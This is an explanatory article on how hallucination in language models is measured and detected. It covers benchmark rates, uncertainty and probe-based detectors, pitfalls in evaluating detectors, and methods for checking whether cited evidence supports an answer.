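For three of the four subjects, the denominator is the number of claims that the grader extracted and could check. A refusal contains no such claims, so it is not counted, and the result resembles the 14% in the example above. For programming, the grader looks for packages, imports and function calls that do not exist, and the rate is the share of replies containing at least one. The headline average gives the four subjects equal weight, so it combines three rates per claim with one rate per reply.

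Rates per reply are usually much higher than rates per claim. If each claim in a reply had a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a reply with 50 claims would have a 64% chance of containing at least one error. In its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a single material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

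The grader makes mistakes too. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours each checking more than 120 claims from ten replies about research. The grader agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of judgments about whether the reference was right, but on only 87.9% of judgments about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgments about support. With that much disagreement, a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

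A model's hallucination rate can also vary with its reasoning setting and the length of the conversation. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off and 25.7% at the highest setting, though it was higher at the medium setting (33.5%) than at the low one (28.8%). Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed near 45% at all three settings tested, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. In the subjects that require citations, rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming, rates fell in later turns, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

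### Whether web search helps

Web search substantially lowers hallucination rates on HalluHard. Fan and colleagues ran two models with and without it:

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
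| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

GPT-5.2 used reasoning in both cases. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives the averages correctly. In two individual comparisons, the hallucination rate was higher with search: by 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 on programming and by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on legal cases. Both increases could easily be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points for programming, with 600 replies in each condition, and at least 1.7 points for legal cases.

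Search reduced faulty references more than it reduced unsupported content. On the research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share with content that the source did not support also fell, but was still 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2, partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic sources and GPT-5.2 on research papers, which may explain why GPT-5.2 had more unsupported content.

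So invented references have become much less of a problem for models that can search, at least in this test, while misdescribed sources remain common. Voss cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. This is a count, not a rate, so it could rise even if each model fabricates fewer citations than before, because more lawyers use AI or because judges and opponents check more carefully.

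Fan and colleagues published their results in February 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Within each family, more capable models hallucinated less. For example, the average rate without search fell from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. The best models of late 2026 would therefore probably hallucinate less than those in the table.

### Which questions the test asks

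The rate also depends on which questions a test asks. With web search and reasoning, GPT-5 answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. About 3% of the test's reference answers are wrong, which leaves very little room for improvement. HalluHard avoids this ceiling partly by asking about obscure material. Half of its research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations.

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared obscure but real papers and artworks with invented ones. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to give false answers about the obscure ones. This fits the evidence that a familiar name can stop a model from refusing, since an obscure item, unlike an invented one, may have appeared in the training data. A test built on invented names can therefore make a model look more cautious than it would be about real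 but little-known subjects.

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* gives models short documents to summarize and measures how often they add claims that the documents do not support. Vectara's own detection model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, grades the summaries. The test measures faithfulness to a source, so a low rate does not show that a model will answer factual questions correctly from memory. A model could also do well by copying a single sentence from the document, because the test does not penalize omissions. Vectara has switched to a larger and harder set of documents, so rates from before and after the change are not comparable.

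Google's FACTS suite combines several kinds of task, including questions about images and questions that a model must answer from memory, which use Wikipedia as the authority. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, written for journalists, reports that accuracy on the image tasks was below 50% and that a Google model led Google's own ranking. The suite also measures a "hedging rate", which is how often a model avoids committing to an answer. Subtracting a model's accuracy from 100% would therefore overstate its hallucination rate, because the result includes hedged answers. In the example of 100 questions, that calculation gives 40%, although the model made only 10 false statements.

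## How can a hallucination be detected without a source to check against?

When there is no document or answer key, a detector has to rely on the model itself. It can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, examine the numbers the model computes while writing, or use the model's own confidence. These methods estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, but they can't confirm that it is right.

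Researchers usually evaluate a detector by its AUROC (often shortened to AUC), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers, so users still have to choose the risk score above which they treat an answer as suspect. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

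### Asking the same question several times

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each sentence by how well the other responses agree with it. The method assumes that a model reproduces facts it can recall and varies the details it invents, as Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) explain in *External Observers May See More Clearly*. It needs only the model's text, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are closed.

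Two answers can differ in wording and still agree, as "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" do. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures disagreement in meaning. The method is meant to detect what the paper calls confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick each word. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might give the correct answer, KRAS G12C, on one attempt and KRAS G12D on the next.

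The method first has the model answer the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. A second model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, then judges whether each of two answers entails the other in the context of the question. If both entailments hold, the answers go into the same group. Finally, the method computes the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The standard version weights answers by the probabilities the model gave them, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counts work about as well.

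In an invented example, a model is asked ten times what year a bridge opened. It answers 1931 six times, 1932 three times and 1935 once. The entropy of these answers is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. Ten different years would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten answers. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would give ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, the highest possible value for three.

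Ten answers of 1931 would give an entropy of 0, even if the bridge opened in 1932. All answers to a question also share one score. In the 6–3–1 case, it is 0.90 whether the model tells the user 1931 or 1935, so a right answer can score as high as a wrong one.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They withheld the passages that accompany the questions because the models made too few errors to study when given them. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wording and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations. P(True), in which the model is shown its own sampled answers and asked whether its main answer is true, scored 0.698.

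The grouping step can fail. When a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

Comparing samples of longer text takes extra steps, because a regenerated paragraph may cover different facts. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. They then averaged the entropy across the questions for each claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true.

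All this sampling takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a small classifier that instead predicts the semantic entropy from the model's activations during a single answer. This takes less compute but is somewhat less accurate.

### Errors that stay the same

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method, semantic entropy, does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training text repeated a misconception. They argue that confabulations must still be a main kind of error, because semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could in principle catch other kinds too. This evidence is indirect, since the classifier may just have been weak.

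Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked at repeated errors more directly. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, such as more than ten different answers or the same wrong answer at least half the time. They tried to predict this pattern from the model's activations. Across four models, the AUC was 0.84–0.90 for questions with many different answers but only 0.59–0.67 for consistently wrong ones. So the errors that sampling is most likely to miss were also harder to identify from the activations.

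Coincidental patterns in training data can produce errors of this kind. Suppose most people with a certain surname in the training text are Norwegian. A model may then call a Danish person with that name Norwegian every time, with high confidence. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of such misleading correlations and found that stronger correlations made detectors perform worse, including both those based on confidence and those based on internal states.

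### Probes on a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each of its layers for each fragment of text, or token. To train a probe, researchers have the model answer questions with known answers, label each answer right or wrong, and save the activations from a chosen layer and token. They then fit a formula such as

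p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Only w and b change during training, so the model itself behaves as before. The finished probe needs no answer key and no extra samples. It does need access to the model's internals, which customers of closed commercial models do not usually have.

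How well a probe detects errors depends a good deal on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the tokens of "Hartford" determine whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues found that the signal was fairly strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at these exact answer tokens. For Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe on TriviaQA scored 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the last token, which earlier studies had often used. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was much smaller, with 0.81 at the last token and 0.83 at the answer.

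Unlike semantic entropy, a probe can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues used one to choose among 30 sampled answers. For some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. The activations evidently carried information about the right answer that the model's usual way of choosing words did not use.

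However, probes transfer poorly to new datasets. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one of ten datasets and tested them on the others, most scores were above chance, but the probes rarely beat a simple measure based on the probabilities of the answer tokens, which needs no training. Transfer worked better between tasks that require similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. This is evidence against a single internal marker of truth that a probe could use on every task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends always testing a detector on a different dataset from the one used to train or tune it.

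A signal that detects hallucinations also may not provide a way to control them. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found no support for the common assumption that altering a model's activations along a probe's direction controls hallucination.

### Finding false details in long answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false details, so a single score for the whole answer is of little use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token for hallucination as the model writes it. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations, which have clear boundaries. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each entity as supported or not, and the researchers trained the probes on about 25,000 labelled responses. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it, because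 only part of the entity may be wrong, such as the last digits of the year in "born in 2002".

They trained a linear probe, which uses the formula above, and a LoRA probe, which also adds small trainable components to the model. These are the AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
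| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It detected hallucinations better in short answers than in long ones, perhaps because in long text a model is often unsure only about phrasing. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it beat the linear probe on TriviaQA by 0.94 to 0.92. *Detection Without Correction* found the same on TriviaQA for every model it tested above 410 million parameters, with a gap of up to 0.157. The case for probes is therefore strongest for long answers.

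A probe with an AUC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the true entities in LongFact, the LoRA probe catches 72% of the false ones. If 100 of 1,000 entities were false, it would flag 72 of them and 90 true ones, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. Obeso and colleagues also had the model stop and abstain whenever a score passed a threshold. Abstaining often enough to reduce hallucination meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers, and they consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

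The labels were imperfect too. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUC on short ones, while probes trained on short answers lost about 0.10 on long ones. A probe attached to one model also worked on text from another, usually scoring within 0.02–0.04 of its score on its own model's text. Gupta and Buscaldi found that an outside model, even a smaller one, could match or beat the model that wrote the text at locating where a hallucination begins. These results cast doubt on the idea that a probe reveals a model's private knowledge of its own errors, since a second model processing the same text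 can do as well.

Locating the exact start of a hallucination is much harder than ranking entities. For the small model SmolLM2, Gupta and Buscaldi's most precise detector was right about 54% of the starting points it flagged, and it found 23% of the actual starting points. Its AUROC was about 0.90. Only 2.4% of the tokens were starting points, and when errors are this rare, a detector can rank tokens well overall and still be wrong about half the time it flags one.

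Some developers now train models with probes. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used one pair of probes to find doubtful claims by Google's Gemma-3-12B and another to grade the model's attempts to retract or correct them. The grades served as rewards in reinforcement learning. Hallucination fell by 58% when the probes kept running after training and picked the best of 32 attempted corrections. Of those 58 points, only 10 came from the model making fewer initial errors. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which seems to have reduced errors in later sentences, and 13 came from the corrections themselves.

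### The model's own confidence

A detector can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its words, or ask the model to state how sure it is. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches in *OpenHalDet*, a test of 16 detectors on 17 datasets. On question answering, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.62–0.68 across four open models. They also asked each model whether its own answer was true or false, and used the probability of the word "False" as the risk score. This method did better for all four models, with an AUROC of 0.68–0.77. The probabilities apparently held information that the models' stated confidence did not.

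On other tasks, stated confidence was often close to useless, scoring 0.51–0.56 on summaries and 0.50–0.69 on tasks that require the model to call a software tool. Averaged over all tasks, Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence scored 0.58, compared with 0.68–0.69 for two versions of SelfCheckGPT.

These scores measure ranking, but a reader who sees "90% confident" also needs the figure to be calibrated. A model that assigned 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, even though it was badly overconfident about the wrong ones. Conversely, a model that gets 60% of its answers right and always gives 60% confidence is calibrated on average, but its confidence doesn't help a reader identify the wrong answers. Li and colleagues conclude that self-reported confidence is poorly aligned with truthfulness, though they did not measure calibration separately.

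A model also needs calibrated confidence to meet the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose. A probe might give a better confidence estimate than the model's own statement, since Prasad and colleagues report that their probes are well calibrated.

The models in Li and colleagues' main comparison have 3 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) improved with model size, so self-assessment may work better in larger models than Li and colleagues' results suggest.

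### How tests inflated detectors' scores

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers were wrong. Many studies labelled answers automatically with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. A common rule counts any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", one of its six words matches. The score is 2 × 1/(6 + 1), or about 0.29, so the rule labels a correct answer as a hallucination.

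*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-scored existing detectors with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human judges far more often than ROUGE did. For Mistral-7B on real Google queries, the AUROC of perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's own words were under its predictions, fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the new ones. The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score, but the drop is 31% of the original score. Semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729 in the same test and was the most stable method overall. With Llama-3.1-8B the changes were smaller, and some detectors scored higher with the new labels.

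The length of an answer explains part of the inflation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a detector that uses this probability rates long answers as uncertain. ROUGE also tends to mark long answers as wrong. The detector and the labels then agree because of length, regardless of whether the answers are true. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that any such shared bias systematically distorts AUROC. Random errors in the labels are less harmful, because they pull all scores towards 0.5 without favouring one detector.

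Researchers disagree about whether an answer's length is itself a useful signal. In "The Illusion of Progress", wrong answers tended to be longer even with the better labels, and the average length of the sampled answers scored 0.71–0.72, close to or above some elaborate detectors. Santilli and colleagues found that length did well against word-overlap labels but came last when a language model judged correctness, and the language model's judgments agreed best with people's ratings of 450 answers. The two results partly agree, because the length of a single answer also came last for Llama in "The Illusion of Progress", at 0.67, though it beat perplexity for Mistral.

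A simple safeguard is to score a detector separately on short and long answers. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for a detector called the Latent Critic and reports AUROCs of 0.96–0.98 in each quarter of the length range. The AUROC drops to 0.87 for the longest tenth, but this figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 31 answers.

Some test sets reveal which answers are hallucinated. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined six test sets and found that four put both the correct and the hallucinated answer into the prompt. As a control, they built a detector that compares only the wording of the answers, without looking inside the model. It scored 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the most widely used test sets. Their own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

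### Which detectors hold up

Supervised probes have the best record in the more careful comparisons when the test data resembles the training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that DRIFT and SAPLMA, a simple probe from 2023, both scored 0.91 on HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across twelve models, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. Some of the probes' success may still come from wording, since the control that does not use the model scored 0.77 on HaluBench.

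Li and colleagues labelled answers with a language model instead of word overlap. Their AUROCs for question answering put SAPLMA at or near the top for all four models:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (supervised probe) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| MIND (probe trained without truth labels) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Probability of "False" | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
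| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

This comparison favours supervised probes, because each one trained on 60% of the dataset that supplied its test questions. Semantic entropy also scores much lower here than the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten, and their average includes multiple-choice questions and questions with a passage attached. Nobody has established which difference matters. Semantic entropy's scores stay stable when the labels improve, which is an advantage but doesn't guarantee a high score on a new task.

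Results for the same detector can also conflict. MIND scored no more than 0.67 on any collection in "PARALLAX", which used a reimplementation of it. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on retrieved documents, SAPLMA scored 0.46 in "PARALLAX" and 0.70–0.78 in Li and colleagues' study, which generated and labelled new answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method they tried on RAGTruth was close to chance, although one scored 0.78 in their results table.

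A developer who can inspect a model and label a few thousand answers from the intended use has good reason to train a probe, and to compare it with token probabilities and answer length before trusting it. Without labels or access to the model's internals, repeated sampling usually detects hallucinations better than asking the model to rate its confidence.

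## How can one check whether the evidence supports the answer?

One can check an answer against its evidence by splitting the answer into claims, confirming that each cited source exists, comparing any quotation with the source's text, and judging whether the quoted passage entails the claim. Software can match quotations reliably, but entailment is harder to judge, and automatic judges still accept some unsupported claims and reject many supported ones.

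### Splitting the answer into claims

Suppose a user asks about the invented trial report and a model answers, "The trial enrolled 212 patients, and 198 of them completed it." The model quotes "The trial enrolled 212 patients" as evidence, which supports only the first of the answer's two claims. A checker that treats the answer as one unit can only mark it as partly supported. Splitting the answer into "212 patients enrolled in the trial" and "198 patients completed the trial" shows which claim lacks evidence.

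Splitting can lose meaning, though. If a checker divides "Fourteen patients left because of side effects" into "Fourteen patients left" and "Patients had side effects", the report may support both claims without giving side effects as the reason anyone left.

The checker also needs a rule for matching citations to claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on 222 questions about medical guidelines, and counted a citation as covering only the nearest sentence before it that made a claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, a study of AI agents that research a topic on the web, let a citation cover all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. The choice affects the results. GPT-4.1-mini tends to put its citations at the end of an answer, and only half of its claims had a citation under the stricter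 rule.

### Confirming the source and the quotation

If the user supplied the trial report, nobody needs to check that it exists. For other citations, a checker can search an index of publications. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) looked up 40,840 citations written by language models and classed 21.7% as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. No index is complete, and a gap can only make a real source look fabricated, so the lookup alone overstates fabrication. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some invented references combine details of real papers. A checker therefore also has to confirm that the title, authors and identifier belong to the same paper.

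Even a real source on the right topic may not contain the claim. In Onweller and colleagues' test, every link GPT-5.4 cited worked and 93.7% of its citations led to relevant pages, but only 47.7% of them supported the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate, at 76.8%.

The next step is to look for the quoted words in the source. A strict check requires them to match character for character. Zhang and colleagues also accept differences in capitalization or symbols, and an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. Ellipses can make a quotation misleading. For example, a model could assemble the quotation "212 patients … completed the trial" from the trial report. Both fragments appear in the report in that order, so a check that allowed a gap of any length would accept the quotation, although the report gives 198 as the number of patients who completed the trial.

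An exact quotation can also be irrelevant, like the enrolment sentence. More often, at least in Zhang and colleagues' test, a quotation supports only part of a claim. These are some of their results, as percentages of each model's claim sentences:

| Model | Has a verbatim quotation | Quotation fully supports it | Fully supported after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
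| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

For the last column, another model searched the guideline sections that the first model had read. It found most of the missing evidence there, so the usual fault was an incomplete quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted recommended the aspirin without mentioning the 12th week. Only 2 of its 645 claims with verbatim quotations had no support at all. Longer sentences are harder to support in full, and Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, but it scored lower than GPT-5.4 even on sentences of similar length.

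### Who or what judges support

Human raters usually apply a standard called "attributable to identified sources", which Rashkin and colleagues introduced along with the "According to P, s" test. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether they could understand all the information in the response and whether the source fully supported it. A response passes if most raters answer yes to both. Raters don't need a list of approved passages, which is useful because several passages may support the same answer. For example, a trial report might give the completion figure in its abstract, a table and the main text.

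Human rating is slow and expensive, so researchers also use entailment models, which take a passage and a claim and estimate whether the passage entails the claim. Bohnet and colleagues found that the results of one such method, AutoAIS, correlated strongly with human ratings. But an entailment model that works on one dataset may fail on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight automatic scorers with human labels. These are some of the AUROCs for telling supported claims from unsupported ones:

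| Scorer | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) | HAGRID (long answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| BERTScore (similarity of wording) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| MiniCheck (built for checking claims) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The general entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA and HAGRID but little better than chance on LFQA. This may be because LFQA's evidence passages are much longer than HAGRID's. LFQA's long answers can't fully explain the result, because HAGRID's answers are also long.

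A large language model can also act as the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.73–0.92 on the four datasets where Ding and colleagues tried it, so it avoided the worst failures, but it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15% of the items. Agreement between two judges also cannot replace human labels. Ding and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people.

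Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight large models as judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations from a single long report with many planted errors. Only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims. The judges' F1 scores were 0.65–0.75. F1 combines the share of accepted citations that supported their claims with the share of supporting citations that the judge accepted. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the differences between the judges' scores could be due to chance.

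The checkers erred mostly by being too strict. They rejected at least 86% of the claims with each type of planted error, but also 18–47% of the citations that did support their claims. Leung and colleagues used a version of the same checking procedure as Onweller and colleagues, so the support rates in the earlier study may be too low.

Models used as judges can also be too lenient, particularly when a passage is on the right topic. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered genuine legal citations and gave the cited text to 14 configurations of large models. When the citation pointed to an unrelated case, the models caught 93–100% of the errors. When it pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in legal briefs. In one example, a court opinion quoted a statement about reading claims in context, but the altered citation led to a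 page about competition between casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed an invented supporting sentence to that page.

Catching many of these errors didn't require judging entailment. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the legal text contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. Matching the quotation against that page, rather than the whole case, would have exposed the error. Verma instead told the models to check the specific page for the quoted words and for support. On court opinions, GPT-5 then caught 68.8% of the wrong pages, up from 55.5%, but it also flagged 16.9% of the valid citations, up from 11.6%.

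The evaluators tested in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) were also poor at recognizing partial support, though training on examples helped a great deal. The paper sorts evidence into supportive, partially supportive, contradictory and irrelevant. For the claim that 198 of 212 patients completed the trial, a sentence that gives only the number who completed it is partially supportive, because it leaves out how many enrolled.

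Judges seem to do better when the evidence is short. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge only a claim, the question and a few quotations, and its kappa with two human raters was 0.86 and 0.81. But that test covered just 70 cases, and both raters had co-written the paper. Even perfect judgments of entailment wouldn't show whether the model had used the passage.

### Checking claims against retrieved documents

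If an answer has no citations, the checker has to find evidence itself. FActScore (2023) splits a biography into short factual claims, retrieves Wikipedia passages for each one and reports the percentage of claims that the passages support. SAFE (2024) has a language model search Google for each claim and judge it from the results. More recent systems often start from the answer's own citations. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), for example, uses a large model to extract claims and check each one against the citations next to it.

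These methods can give different results for the same answer. Suppose a model claims that 198 patients completed the trial but cites the sentence about enrolment. A checker that tests the answer against the whole report will find the sentence about completion and accept the claim, but one that tests whether the cited evidence supports the answer will reject it. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) measures the two separately, using FActScore for how many claims are factual and AutoAIS for how many sentences are supported by their citations.

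FActScore's percentage depends on what the checker can retrieve. A true claim about an obscure person may be marked unsupported because Wikipedia doesn't mention it. Like Vectara's leaderboard, the percentage doesn't measure omissions.

### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark, which has two widely used measures of citation quality. One of them, citation recall, is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. An entailment model checks each sentence against all of its cited passages together. A sentence without a citation scores 0.

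Citation precision is the share of citations that are attached to a fully supported sentence and are not superfluous. A citation is superfluous if its passage can't support the sentence alone but the sentence's other citations together can.

Suppose an answer has four sentences. The first three are supported, the fourth is not, and [3] adds nothing to [2]:

| Sentence | Citations | Supported? | Citations that count |
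|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1] | Yes | [1] |
| 2 | [2][3] | Yes | [2] |
| 3 | [4] | Yes | [4] |
| 4 | [5] | No | None |

Recall is 3/4, because three of the four sentences are supported. Precision is 3/5, because three of the five citations count. Citation [5] does not count because its sentence is unsupported.

A citation can be necessary to support a claim without being sufficient on its own. For example, the claim that 14 patients did not complete the trial needs support from both the enrolment sentence and the completion sentence, so citations to both would count. If two passages each supported a claim alone, citations to both would also count, because Gao and colleagues didn't want to penalize writers for citing extra sources.

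The weakness of both measures is that they depend on the entailment model. Gao and colleagues found that its results matched human judgments 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Precision is harder to measure partly because the model has no category for partial support, so a passage that supports half of a sentence can look superfluous.

### Scoring the answer and the evidence together

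Good citation scores don't guarantee good answers. Gao and colleagues show that a system could copy the first two sentences of the top search result, cite that result and earn almost perfect recall and precision, while often failing to answer the question. Reporting a separate score for correct answers helps, but two averages still don't show how often both are right. Consider two invented systems that each answer 100 questions:

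| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and evidence both right | 70 | 50 |
| Only the answer right | 10 | 30 |
| Only the evidence right | 0 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 |

Both systems have 80% of answers right and 70% of evidence right. But System A gets both right on 70% of questions and System B on only 50%, and System B gives three times as many correct answers with wrong evidence. In general, if a is the share of right answers and e is the share of right evidence,

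a + e − 1 ≤ share with both right ≤ the smaller of a and e

Multiplying the average scores for the answers and the evidence would give 56% here, which is correct only if the two kinds of error are independent. The evaluator therefore has to score the answer and the evidence together on each question before averaging.

Two datasets from 2018 established the practice of scoring a system's evidence along with its answer. One of them, FEVER, contains claims to check against Wikipedia. When Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim, a system earns credit only if it gives the right verdict and a complete set of evidence sentences. The best system its creators built gave the right verdict for 50.9% of claims, but its score fell to 31.9% when the evidence also had to be right.

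HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, also gives partial credit. For each question, it multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the evidence, does the same for recall, and combines the two products into a joint F1. Suppose a model gives the exact answer and returns four sentences as evidence, including the two it needed. The answer has a precision and recall of 1, while the evidence has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. The joint precision is therefore 1/2, the joint recall is 1, and the joint F1 is 2 × (1/2 × 1)/(1/2 + 1), or about 0.67. A completely wrong answer scores 0 however good its evidence is. Strict Attributed Accuracy, a score from the CiteVQA benchmark, requires both the answer and the evidence to be right.

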